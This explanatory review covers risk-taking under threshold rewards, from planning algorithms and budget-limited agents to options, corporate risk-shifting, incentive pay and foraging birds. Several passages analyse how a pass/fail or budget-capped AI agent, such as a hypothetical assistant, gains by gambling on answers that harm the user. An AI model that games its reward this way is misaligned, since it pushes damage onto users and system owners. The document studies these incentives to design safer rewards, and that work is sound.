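Kane and Simmons (2012), in *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, used an approximation to avoid this difficulty. They computed several policies in advance, one that maximised the average reward and others that accepted more risk. They ran each policy many times to estimate the distribution of its total future reward from each state. At every step, their agent calculated how much more reward it needed to reach its target, looked up which policy was most likely to collect that much, and took that policy's next action.

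To produce the risky policies, they maximised the average of δ^R, where R is the total reward and δ is a number above 1. This function is convex, so it favours risk, and more so as δ grows. Because δ^(past + future) equals δ^past times δ^future, past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same factor, and the agent can ignore them. The risky policies therefore needed no extra states, and only the switching rule depended on the running total.

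One test was a pizza delivery on a ten-by-ten grid. Delivery earned 50 points, each move deducted points, and the driver succeeded if the total for the trip was above a set threshold. An ordinary move deducted 6 points and advanced the driver one square 80% of the time. A risky move deducted 2 points and usually left the driver in the same place, but it advanced one square 9% of the time and two squares 7% of the time. On average, the driver lost 7.5 points per square advanced with ordinary moves and about 8.7 with risky ones. Risky moves were therefore worse on average, but a driver who had a lucky run of them lost very few points.

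The other test used a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. Mario earned 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin or monster, and lost 10 for dying. The risky policies more often chose to collect every coin or fight every monster in sight, which could earn more but kept Mario in danger longer. Kane and Simmons ran this test both in a simplified model of the game and in the game itself. A run succeeded if Mario's score, with later points counting for less, was above the threshold.

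| Test | Threshold | Success with the best-average policy | Success with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | −100 | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| Pizza | −88.5 | 37.2% | 61.6% |
| Mario, simplified model | 30 | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Mario, simplified model | 100 | 8.1% | 26.2% |
| Mario, actual game | 30 | 16.2% | 17.9% |

In both the pizza test and the simplified Mario model, switching helped more when the threshold was harder to reach, as the theory predicts. At the threshold of 100, the best-average policy succeeded in 81 of 1,000 runs, and switching succeeded in 262.

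The result in the actual game is much weaker. Of 1,000 levels, the switching agent alone succeeded on 107 and the best-average agent alone on 90. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Switching gave no improvement at a threshold of 80, close to the most the agent could score. The agent's estimates of the odds were probably less accurate in the actual game.

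The pizza problem was small enough for Kane and Simmons to compute the exact solution by including the running total in the state. This increased the number of states from 200 to 30,000 and the computing time from a few seconds to about 18 hours. The exact policy did not do significantly better than switching. It used more risky moves as the driver's costs approached the limit, and returned to ordinary moves once the costs had exceeded it. The driver probably stopped taking risks because Kane and Simmons had added a small reward for delivering the pizza even after that point.

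In all these tests, researchers gave a planner a model of its world and had it maximise the chance of exceeding a threshold. The results show that the best behaviour is risky when the agent is behind, but not how readily an agent would learn that behaviour by trial and error.

### Planning over the whole range of outcomes

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues developed a more general method in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025). Ordinary dynamic programming stores the average future reward for each state. Their version stores the whole distribution of future rewards and adds to the state a quantity they call stock, which tracks the reward collected so far. To maximise the chance of exceeding a target, the agent starts with a stock of minus the target and tries to finish above zero. They prove that their method finds an optimal policy for this objective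 if the task has a fixed maximum number of steps.

Without a maximum, the method can fail, as an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues shows. An agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or take nothing and wait. Its goal is to collect more than zero. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, but a delayed reward is still more than zero, so waiting one more step never lowers the chance of success. The planner can therefore rate waiting as highly as finishing at every step, and an agent that always waits never collects anything. This can't happen under the ordinary objective, because delaying the reward lowers the average. An agent that only needs to pass has no reason to hurry unless it has a deadline.

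The stock also lets one trained agent pursue different targets. If each apple in a room is worth 1 point and the agent is rewarded for finishing with a stock as close to zero as possible, it collects three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent this way to reach particular scores in the Atari game Pong.

They also discuss an objective that explicitly favors risk, the average of the best outcomes. If the objective is the average of the best 10%, a method that scores 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise has a value of 100, while a method that always scores 60 has a value of only 60. They argue that this suits problems such as searching for faster ways to multiply matrices, because an exceptional solution is very valuable and anyone can discard a bad one. It also suits a coding agent that works on a copy of a program, if the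 developer deletes the failed attempts, but not an agent working on the only copy of a customer's records.

### Agents that stop when a budget runs out

This incentive can also arise without a threshold. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose reward is proportional to its results. The agent starts with a budget that rises with each gain and falls with each loss. If the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop, and any further loss falls on someone else, much as a company's creditors bear the losses that its shareholders don't.

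If the budget is b and the outcome is worth R, the agent's effective reward is the larger of R and −b. With a budget of 10, losses of 20 and 100 both count as a loss of 10. The agent still maximises its average reward, but with each loss capped at b.

Their example is an assistant that tries to satisfy a person by answering their questions. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and if it falls to zero, the person ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1 point, or it can answer. A moderate answer earns 10 points 90% of the time and loses 20 points otherwise. A very detailed answer, which they call extreme, earns 10 points 95% of the time and loses 100 points otherwise.

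| Action | True average | Average with one round left and a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the person, but the extreme one is best for the assistant. The extreme answer wins slightly more often, and although a failure does 100 points of damage, the assistant loses only 10. With one round left, the extreme answer is still better for the assistant at any budget below 50. Above 50, the assistant would lose enough from a failure that the moderate answer is better for it.

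Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the budget is small enough and the end is close enough, the agent prefers the action with the best average gain from good outcomes, however bad its bad outcomes are. They call this risk-seeking. It differs slightly from variance-seeking, because the agent's preference depends on how often an action succeeds and how much it then gains, not on the spread itself. In the assistant example the two coincide, since the extreme answer also has the wider spread.

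The assistant gains from every extra point above zero, unlike an agent with a pass/fail reward. But both have a flat region in their payoffs, where a worse result leaves them no worse off than a bad one.

### More time can make the agent cautious

The same agent can become more careful than its user would like if it has many rounds left, because it loses all later rewards when its budget runs out. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that if those later rewards are valuable enough, an agent with a small budget chooses whichever action is most likely to keep the budget from running out, even if that action earns much less.

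In the assistant example, an assistant with a low budget stops choosing the extreme answer once the conversation length passes a threshold between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation shows why. With 200 rounds left at about 7 points each, the rest of the conversation is worth about 1,400 points. The extreme answer has a 5% chance of losing all of it, an expected loss of about 70 points. The safe alternative is to ask for more detail eleven times, which raises the budget from 10 to 21, enough to survive one bad moderate answer. This gives up about 66 points, because each question earns 1 point instead of 7. With 100 rounds left, the expected loss from the extreme answer is only about 35 points, so the assistant is better off choosing it.

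Near the end of a conversation, the assistant risks answers that could do serious harm. Early in a long conversation, it asks a run of questions when a moderate answer would have been better on average. The person wants neither of these. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action that is best on average, and the budget needed for this falls as the end approaches.

In a second example, a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money. The golden coin averages zero, so someone who had to cover the full losses would never choose it. But with three rounds to play, starting with the golden coin and then playing well leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with the silver coin. With ten rounds,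 playing the silver coin every time guarantees $11, while starting with the golden coin averages only about $10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on the coin game. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the three-round game, all three reasoning models chose the golden coin when the prompt told them to think for as long as they needed, and the silver coin when it told them to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver. In the ten-round game, all five chose silver.

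Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that this small demonstration isn't a statistical test. The prompt asked the models to maximise their expected returns, so the demonstration shows that they could work out the incentive when asked. It doesn't test whether training would produce the behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, also reached the right choice for the wrong reason in the ten-round game. It counted the whole $10 as a loss, which would have favoured silver for any number of rounds, although it had limited the loss to the player's money in the three-round game.

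### Changing the reward or the horizon

A larger penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help in this model. If the penalty for the extreme answer's failure were 1,000 points instead of 100, the assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safer action more attractive instead. They prove that this can always work if the two actions share no possible outcomes, because the designer can then raise the reward for the safer action's outcomes without raising the dangerous action's reward. They assume that the designer can reward outcomes but not actions directly.

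In the assistant example, only asking for more detail leads to a neutral reaction. With one round left and a budget of 10, the designer would have to raise the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9 before the assistant would choose to ask. Raising the reward for a satisfied reaction would not help, because the extreme answer produces satisfaction more often than the moderate one. If the higher reward for a neutral reaction applied at every budget, it would exceed the moderate answer's average of 7, and the assistant could keep asking questions when the person wanted an answer. The designer therefore needs to limit the increase to low budgets, which the proposal allows.

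The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by how much more likely the safer action is to keep the agent going, so the horizon has to be much longer when that difference is small. But a very long horizon produces the excessive caution described above.

How far the warning about penalties applies to a trained agent depends on what limits its losses. If a trading agent's reward is the change in an account balance that can't fall below zero, the developer can't increase the agent's loss by making the worst trades look worse. But a developer who computes the reward separately can subtract the full 100 points when a conversation ends badly. The extreme answer then averages 4.5 again and the moderate answer 7, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the extreme one in the last round.

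## Option holders and insolvent firms compared with pass/fail agents

The assistant with a small budget gambled because it could lose at most 10 points, however much harm it did. Option holders and shareholders also have a limit on what they can lose, and since the 1970s economists have studied how that limit affects risk-taking. Their theory predicts that the shareholders of a failing firm will gamble with its assets. Researchers have found this in some firms and the opposite in others, and the differences between those firms help show when a pass/fail agent is likely to gamble.

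### Call options and binary options

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. If the strike is $100 and the share ends at $130, the holder buys it for $100, sells it for $130 and keeps $30. If the share ends at $70 or at $10, the holder lets the option lapse and gets nothing. The payoff is flat below the strike and rises dollar for dollar above it, so it is convex.

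For this reason, a wider spread around the same average never lowers a call option's average payoff. With a strike of $100, the option pays nothing if the share is certain to end at $100. If the share is equally likely to end at $80 or $120, the option pays $10 on average, and if the two prices are $60 and $140, it pays $20 on average. The same holds when the average share price is above the strike. The option pays $20 if the share is certain to end at $120, and $30 on average if the share is equally likely to end at $80 or $160. A spread that stays on one side of the strike, such as $110 or $130, leaves the average payoff unchanged.

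A binary option with the same strike, like the one Browne's investor replicated, pays the same fixed sum whether the price ends at $101 or $300. Widening the spread of possible prices above the strike therefore adds nothing to the payoff, but if the spread reaches below the strike, the holder can lose the whole sum.

The table values the call option with the standard formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, and the binary option with the matching formula. Both options have a strike price of $100 and one year to expiry. The binary option pays $100, and the interest rate is zero.

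| Share price now | Call, 20% volatility | Call, 40% | Call, 80% | Binary, 20% volatility | Binary, 40% | Binary, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $1.19 | $6.39 | $19.00 | $11.20 | $22.43 | $24.86 |
| $100 | $7.97 | $15.85 | $31.08 | $46.02 | $42.07 | $34.46 |
| $120 | $22.15 | $29.19 | $45.03 | $79.15 | $60.09 | $43.17 |

More volatility raises the call's value at every share price, but it raises the binary option's value only when the share price is far enough below the strike. The share price must be more than about 2% below the strike at a volatility of 20%, 8% at 40% and 27% at 80%. This is because a share price in this model can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. If volatility grows while the average stays the same, a few very large gains must balance many losses, so the share ends below its average more often.

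A pass/fail agent in effect holds a binary option on its own performance, with the threshold as the strike and the reward as the fixed payout. Unlike most buyers of options on shares, the agent can also choose how volatile its performance is, because it chooses its own method.

A call option is equivalent to a set of binary options with different strikes. For example, an agent that earns one point for each test it passes beyond the fifth would earn the same from five one-point pass/fail rewards with thresholds of six through ten tests. An agent sure to pass seven tests is ahead on two of these rewards and behind on the other three. A fair gamble puts the two at risk but gives the agent a chance at the three, and on average the gains at least make up for the losses. The holder of a call therefore never has a reason to protect a lead, unless the holder dislikes risk.

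The all-tests reward fits both descriptions. It equals the number of tests passed minus nine, or zero if that is negative, so it is also a call option with a strike of nine on a quantity that can't go above ten.

### Shareholders as option holders

In 1974 Robert Merton applied the same reasoning to companies. Suppose a firm has one debt, due on a set date. If its assets are worth more than the debt on that date, the shareholders repay it and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the creditors take them and the shareholders get nothing, but limited liability means they don't owe the difference. Equity, the shareholders' stake, is therefore a call option on the firm's assets with a strike equal to the debt.

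The $80 row of the table then describes a firm with assets of $80 million and a debt of $100 million due in a year. If the assets have a volatility of 20%, the shares are worth $1.19 million and the debt $78.81 million. If the managers swap the assets for others of equal value but with 40% volatility, the shares are worth $6.39 million and the debt $73.61 million. The firm is still worth $80 million, but the swap has moved $5.2 million from the creditors to the shareholders. Economists call this risk-shifting, and usually trace the idea to a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling.

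Risk-shifting can also destroy value. Suppose the same firm must repay its debt soon and can first take a gamble that has a 20% chance of leaving its assets worth 150 and otherwise leaves them worth 40.

| | Without the gamble | Gamble succeeds (20%) | Gamble fails (80%) | Average with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 80 | 150 | 40 | 62 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Creditors | 80 | 100 | 40 | 52 |

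The gamble lowers the average value of the assets by 18, but the shareholders gain 10 because they had nothing to lose. The creditors lose 28, which is the shareholders' gain plus the fall in asset value. The shareholders would accept any gamble that had some chance of leaving the firm worth more than 100, however low its average payoff.

A pass/fail agent with 80 points and a threshold of 100 would also take this gamble, because it raises the agent's chance of success from zero to 20%. The gamble has a 20% chance of adding 70 and otherwise subtracts 40. Shareholders, however, can gain from it even when the firm can pay its debts. If the firm has assets of 110, their stake is 10, and the gamble would turn this into a 20% chance of 80, an average of 16. They should refuse only once the assets exceed 117.5. A pass/fail agent with 110 points should refuse, because it has already passed and the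 gamble would cut its chance of success from 100% to 20%.

An insolvent firm's shareholders and a pass/fail agent can also choose different gambles when both are behind. Suppose the firm with assets of 80 has a second gamble, which leaves it with 105 with a 60% chance and 40 otherwise. This gamble loses an average of only 1. A pass/fail agent would prefer it because it gives a 60% chance of passing, compared with 20% for the first gamble. The shareholders would prefer the first, more wasteful gamble, which gives them 10 on average instead of 3. A pass/fail agent gains nothing extra from a very large win, so an insolvent firm can have the stronger incentive to take a long shot.

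| | Holder of a call option | Shareholders of an insolvent firm | Pass/fail agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from success | Grows with the share price, without limit | Grows with the firm's value, without limit | Fixed |
| Who bears the losses | The owners of the shares | Creditors, or an insurer of bank deposits | Whoever owns or uses the work |
| Effect of more spread when ahead | Raises the option's value or leaves it unchanged | Raises the shares' value or leaves it unchanged | Lowers the chance of success |
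| What may restrain gambling | Dislike of risk, monitoring by the board | Reputation, covenants, the need to borrow again | Penalties in the reward, limits on what the agent can do |

Covenants are conditions in a loan contract. A financial covenant might require the borrower to keep its debts below a set multiple of its earnings. If the borrower breaches it, the lender can demand changes or early repayment.

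### Do options make executives take more risk?

Many companies pay their executives partly in call options on the company's shares. By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half the pay of chief executives at S&P 500 companies. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, note that many firms later switched to shares that pay nothing below a performance threshold and increasing amounts above it. By 2008, nearly 40% of share and option awards had such a condition.

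An executive who dislikes risk may respond to options by taking less of it. Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that options have two opposing effects. The flat part of the payoff makes a wider spread of share prices attractive, but options also make the executive's wealth more sensitive to the share price. For example, an executive might hold options on 100,000 shares with a strike of $50 when the share price is $100. She has $5 million at stake, and she loses $100,000 for each dollar the share price falls, as if she owned the shares, until it reaches $50 and her payoff becomes flat. If the options are most of her wealth, she may well want a steadier share price.

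Jennifer Carpenter's 2000 model, in which a risk-averse manager receives a call option on the assets he controls, also makes mixed predictions about risk-taking. The volatility he chooses grows without limit as the value of the assets approaches zero. But it is sometimes lower than he would choose if he were investing his own money, and giving him more options reduces it. The theory therefore predicts gambling most clearly for a manager who is far behind.

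Shue and Townsend measured the net effect. Firms with promising but risky projects may grant more options for that reason, so comparing executives with many and few options would mislead. Instead, they relied on boards often setting option grants in cycles of about two years. Under one common plan, a chief executive receives options of the same value each year of a cycle, and the value usually jumps when a new cycle starts. They predicted the start of each cycle from the length of the previous one, so an executive with cycles starting in 1990 and 1992 would be due for a new one in 1994. They then checked whether risk rose in the predicted years.

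Shue and Townsend's second test used executives who received a fixed number of options each year, so the value of their grants rose with the share price. They compared how these executives' firms and the firms of executives on fixed-value plans responded to general market movements, which no executive controls.

Both tests used data on chief executives from 1992 to 2010 and gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the firm's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of the increase came from borrowing, which makes shares riskier even if the firm's business stays the same. For example, if a firm with assets of 100 loses 10, its shareholders lose 10% of their stake if the firm has no debt and 20% if it has a debt of 50. The effect on investment was modest and generally not statistically significant.

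This is good evidence that executives respond to convex pay, because the two tests rely on different assumptions. But almost all the options had a strike equal to the share price on the day of the grant, so the executives were not behind. The result is also weak evidence about whether they chose worse projects, since they changed the firm's debt more than its investments.

Other evidence on executives is mixed. Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu (2012) studied a 2005 change in accounting rules that led firms to grant far fewer options, and found little evidence that firms then took less risk. Shue and Townsend object that firms that cut options tended to grant more shares, many with thresholds, so total pay may have stayed convex. The rule also affected all firms at once, which left no comparison group. Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn (2013) studied firms that unexpectedly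 faced a greater risk of large losses. Managers with less convex pay did more to reduce risk, for example by borrowing less and holding more cash.

Fund managers are closer to an agent that is behind, since their pay usually depends on their returns over the year. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) cites several studies in which mutual funds and hedge funds took more risk after performing poorly.

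### What distressed firms do

A firm is in distress when it is at serious risk of not repaying its debts. If the simple theory were complete, distressed firms would generally take more risk. In an early test, Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) studied 31 firms that had borrowed heavily and then become distressed, and found no evidence that the firms made unusually risky investments.

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, found signs of gambling by distressed firms in 40 years of data. A healthy firm usually invests less when markets are volatile, because it can wait until the outlook is clearer. Distressed firms invested more in volatile times, and their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. Both patterns fit risk-shifting, but the evidence is indirect, since Eisdorfer inferred the motive from how investment moved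 with volatility.

Gilje (2015), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, measured risk more directly in the oil and gas industry. American firms must report how much they spend on exploratory wells, which they drill to find new fields or reservoirs, and on development wells, which they drill where they already know there is oil or gas. In Gilje's sample of 184 firms from 1997 to 2010, 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. In some years a firm's exploration found reserves worth ten times what it had spent. A well takes only a few weeks or months to drill, so a struggling firm could plausibly rescue itself with one lucky discovery.

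The firms did the reverse. They spent an average of 32% of their investment budgets on exploration. Firms in the quarter of the sample with the most debt relative to their value cut this share by about a fifth of the average. The share was 24% below average in the year before a bankruptcy, but the sample had only 16 bankruptcies.

Firms that plan to drill safer wells might find it easier to borrow, so these patterns don't prove that debt caused the caution. Gilje therefore used two collapses in energy prices, in 1998 and 2008, that markets had not foreseen. In January 2008, for example, traders expected oil to cost about $94 a barrel that December, but it cost $41. Firms with similar debts suffered different losses because some owned more oil and others more gas. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% for the firms that suffered most, and from 4% to 18% for similar firms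 that lost less. The harder-hit firms then cut exploration by more than the others, and the difference was about 75% of the average exploration share. Gilje found no such difference around 2001 and 2005, when prices had not collapsed.

The firms that cut risk most had short-term debt, more bank debt and tighter covenants. None of the loan contracts limited exploration directly, but a firm close to breaching a financial covenant has reason to keep its bank satisfied. The contracts in Gilje's study were not randomly assigned, so firms that accept tight covenants may be more cautious for other reasons.

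Aretz and colleagues found a group of firms that did gamble. They treated hurricanes as random shocks, since firms can't predict them and only about half of the firms with significant exposure buy insurance. They estimated each firm's risk from the industries its divisions operated in, and held each industry's risk constant so that a firm's estimated risk could change only if its mix of businesses changed.

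After a hurricane, this estimate of yearly volatility rose by about 1.2 percentage points for moderately distressed firms, compared with 0.2 for healthy firms that no hurricane had hit. The increase is small in absolute terms but larger than at least 90% of the changes in the whole sample. The moderately distressed firms increased their volatility mainly by closing divisions in safe industries with good prospects. Over the next ten years, they were 6 percentage points more likely to fail than highly distressed firms also hit by a hurricane. Among firms that no hurricane had hit, the moderately distressed were 10 points less likely to fail than the highly distressed. The hurricane-struck firms invested in industries with poor growth prospects, so their creditors probably lost out.

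Highly distressed firms, which had the strongest incentive to gamble, showed no increase in risk. Aretz and colleagues attribute this to creditors. These firms had breached covenants far more often. Even among moderately distressed firms, those that had breached a covenant reduced their risk after a hurricane, while the others raised it.

Earlier work by the same team supports this explanation. *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?* (Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee, 2012) measured how much trouble a firm was really in by the number of years until its bankruptcy, and how much trouble it appeared to be in by a standard credit score. Only the firms that had concealed their trouble shifted risk.

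But the evidence on covenants is not unanimous. Esmer (2010), in *Creditor Control Rights and Managerial Risk Shifting*, found that firms began to invest more in volatile times after they breached a covenant, which is the pattern Eisdorfer took as a sign of gambling. The effect was stronger where the chief executive's wealth rose with volatility. The hurricane study is probably the better guide to what creditors' control does, because it compares firms after an outside shock, while Esmer's measure is indirect. Still, creditors may not always use the power that a breached covenant gives them.

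### Distressed banks

Banks should have an even stronger incentive to gamble, because government deposit insurance gives depositors little reason to withdraw their money when a bank takes risks, and the insurer bears much of the loss if the bank fails. Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance is itself an option whose value to the bank rises with risk. Economists have long called risk-taking by troubled banks "gambling for resurrection". *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) quotes a 2004 paper that lists it among the "typical behaviors for banks experiencing financial distress".

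The usual example is the savings and loan associations, American lenders that specialised in mortgages. Hundreds of them failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Aretz and colleagues cite two 1997 studies by Benjamin Esty, a broad study of the industry and a case study, as showing that the associations increased the risk of their assets in that period.

Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, examined American banks in two decades that included crises, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They counted a bank as distressed in a quarter if it was in the worst tenth on both its equity as a share of its assets and a score that compares its cushion against losses with how much its earnings vary. Banks were distressed in 3% to 4% of bank-quarters, and distressed banks were far more likely than others to fail within three years.

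Over the following year, distressed banks became safer. They raised equity as a share of assets by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis and by less during one. They closed branches, cut staff and dividends, and sold new shares. Their earnings varied less and they had fewer bad loans. They also lent less to their own executives, although managers could easily have used such loans to benefit at the bank's expense. Private and publicly traded banks behaved similarly.

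Some of the improvement may be a selection effect, because a bank picked in one of its worst quarters will often look better a year later whatever it does. Cutting dividends and closing branches are stronger evidence than the ratios because they are decisions. Studying banks one year later could also mislead, since it leaves out those that have already failed. Ben-David and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter, with very similar results, and looked separately at the banks that failed. Those banks also shrank and cut their dividends to zero, but they made large losses and most did not raise new equity.

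Ben-David and colleagues don't rule out the incentive. Some distressed banks may gamble even if the average one doesn't, and the average bank might have cut its risk further without insurance. Banks may also take risks that their accounts don't show, though Ben-David and colleagues think it unlikely that distressed banks cut visible risks while raising hidden ones.

### Why the incentive often does not show in behaviour

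The calculation for the insolvent firm assumed that shareholders get nothing if the gamble fails and that nothing happens afterwards. Real managers usually expect to keep working, and often to keep borrowing. Jensen and Meckling pointed out in 1976 that a manager with a reputation for exploiting creditors will get worse terms on later loans. *Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* gives some support to this, finding that firms' operating risk rises after they borrow, and rises more in firms that don't issue debt again.

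Managers may also lose their jobs if a risky project fails conspicuously, and they don't necessarily share the gains if it succeeds. In that case the manager's payoff is concave even though the shareholders' payoff is convex. Options are meant to bring the manager's payoff closer to the shareholders', which may be why their effect is easier to detect than the effect of distress.

Aretz and colleagues describe two studies of legal changes that weakened the incentive to take risks. One change required managers of firms near insolvency to consider creditors' interests, and the other reformed bankruptcy. Distressed firms' shares became less volatile after both changes. Healthy firms' shares also became less volatile after the first, which the incentive can't easily explain. If firms take less risk when the incentive weakens, at least some of them were acting on it before.

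The null results are therefore weak evidence against the theory of threshold rewards. A distressed firm whose bank watches its spending, or whose managers hope to borrow again, doesn't have a flat payoff below the threshold. The hurricane study and the study of concealed distress are more informative because they compare firms with similar incentives but different freedom to act. In both studies, the firms with more freedom gambled more.

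A language model in training has few of the same restraints. A rollout ends when the task ends, and under a pass/fail reward nothing from a failed attempt carries over to the next one. The agent has no career and no need for another loan. Developers would have to supply the restraints, for example by penalizing damage or by checking the agent's work before it takes a step that it can't undo. Such a check is like a loan covenant because it takes effect before the final result is known. But trained models may not find or prefer the gamble even when nothing stops them, and evidence about firms can't settle whether they do.

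### How to pay an agent that can gamble

Employers could avoid the problem by never offering convex pay, but it is often the cheapest way to get someone to work hard. Very high output is the best evidence of effort, so an employer who pays only for very high output spends little money rewarding luck.

For example, suppose that hard work costs a worker the equivalent of $4 and that output can be 0, 5 or 10 units.

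| | 0 units | 5 units | 10 units | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hard work | 20% | 30% | 50% | 6.5 |
| Without hard work | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.0 |

If the employer pays a bonus only for 10 units, hard work raises the chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points. A $10 bonus is just enough to make the work worthwhile, and it costs the employer $5 on average. If the employer instead pays in proportion to output, the rate must be about $1.14 a unit, because hard work adds 3.5 units on average. The average pay is then $7.43, so the bonus looks much cheaper.

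The $10 bonus no longer motivates hard work if a worker who is about to produce 5 units can take a fair gamble that gives 10 units or none. The gamble makes the 5 units worth $5 to the worker. A hard worker then earns $6.50 on average and an idle one $3, and the $3.50 difference is less than the $4 cost of effort. To restore the incentive, the employer has to raise the bonus to $11.43, which brings the average pay to $7.43. The employer then pays as much as under proportional pay, but has a worker who gambles.

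The example illustrates why pay for a risk-neutral worker should rise linearly with output, as Barron and colleagues found. Their proof covers workers who can't pay the employer more than a fixed amount. If the employer dislikes risk even slightly, no other pay rule is as good.

If the worker dislikes risk, the best pay rule can flatten at high outputs, because extra money means less to someone who already earns a lot. At low outputs, the employer would often prefer incentives that start weak and strengthen as output rises, but these would make gambling attractive, so the best rule makes the worker's utility rise linearly with output there. In general, the worker's utility must be concave in output.

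Moving output between periods has the same effect as gambling. Suppose a salesperson makes five sales a month and gets a bonus in any month with ten. The salesperson can delay one month's five sales to the next and earn a bonus every second month without selling more. Barron and colleagues show that their model also covers this case, and that proportional pay is again the best rule because the salesperson gains nothing by delaying sales.

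Proportional pay becomes expensive when the agent can cause very large losses. If the worker can't pay anything back, pay must be at least zero at the worst possible output and rise from there. Suppose average output is worth $100 and the worker receives 30 cents of each extra dollar. Average pay must then be $30 if the worst possible output is zero, $90 if it is a loss of $200, and $330, more than the work is worth, if it is a loss of $1,000. Barron and colleagues show that as the worst case gets worse without limit, the employer settles for less and less effort, eventually almost none. The employer therefore has good reason to limit the losses the worker can cause before deciding how to pay.

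Their result also covers employers who want risk, such as shareholders who expect the government to rescue their bank. Proportional pay is still the best rule, because a risk-neutral worker paid this way has no preference among fair gambles and is willing to take whichever ones the employer prefers. Proportional pay therefore removes the worker's own reason to gamble but doesn't prevent gambling for someone else's benefit.

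Creditors of the insolvent firm could use the same idea. They could cancel the debt of 100 in return for 80% of the shares, leaving the original shareholders with 20% of whatever the firm is worth. The original shareholders' stake would then be worth 16 without the gamble and 12.4 on average with it, so they should refuse the gamble. The creditors end up with 64 instead of 52. They would get 80 if they could stop the gamble themselves, so the shareholders receive the 16 only because they can gamble.

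## Experiments on animals and people who must reach a target

Lenders and the need to borrow again can stop a struggling firm from gambling. A small bird that hasn't eaten enough to survive the night has no such restraint and nothing further to lose. Since 1980, biologists have tested whether animals in this position take more risk, and psychologists later began testing people who must reach a target number of points.

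### Surviving the night

Rufous hummingbirds weigh about 3.5 grams and reach the Canadian Rockies in May, when nights can still be freezing. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes how they feed every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk, then slow their metabolism and live on their reserves until morning. A few poor choices of flower can leave a bird without enough energy to survive the night, while energy beyond what it needs adds little to its chance of survival. The bird therefore faces a threshold payoff.

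David Stephens turned this into a model in 1981. A bird chooses among food sources, and its reserves at dusk follow a bell curve whose mean μ and standard deviation σ depend on its choice. It survives if its reserves exceed a requirement R, so its chance of survival is Φ((μ − R)/σ), the same formula as for an agent choosing one method under a pass/fail reward. If two food sources have the same μ, the bird should choose the one with the smaller σ when μ is above R and the one with the larger σ when μ is below R.

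Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. An animal has a positive energy budget if its expected intake covers its needs, and a negative one if it doesn't.

Most earlier models assumed that animals maximise their average rate of energy intake. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, illustrates the problem with this assumption using two food sources that both yield 10 joules a minute on average, one with a standard deviation of 10 joules and the other with 1,000. A model based only on averages predicts that an animal will have no preference between them.

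The energy-budget rule predicts which option a bird prefers but not how strongly. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, measure the strength of the preference by how much the choice changes the bird's chance of survival. The table uses their spread and their three averages above the threshold, rescaled so that the bird needs 100 units. The two rows with averages below 100 are calculated with the same formula.

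| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with the constant source | Survival with the variable source (standard deviation 33) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 6% |
| 90 | 0% | 38% |
| 110 | 100% | 62% |
| 150 | 100% | 94% |
| 230 | 100% | over 99.9% |

Choosing the variable source greatly helps a bird that expects 90 units and greatly harms one that expects 110. The choice hardly matters for a bird that expects 230, so natural selection would barely act against one that chose the variable source. The same is true of a bird that expects far too little, because neither source is likely to save it.

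### The junco experiments

In 1980, Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test of the rule, using yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American songbirds. They gave each bird a repeated choice between a constant number of millet seeds and a variable number with the same average, and set the birds' energy budgets through food deprivation and the feeding rate. The same birds preferred the constant option when they could expect enough food for the day and the variable option when they couldn't.

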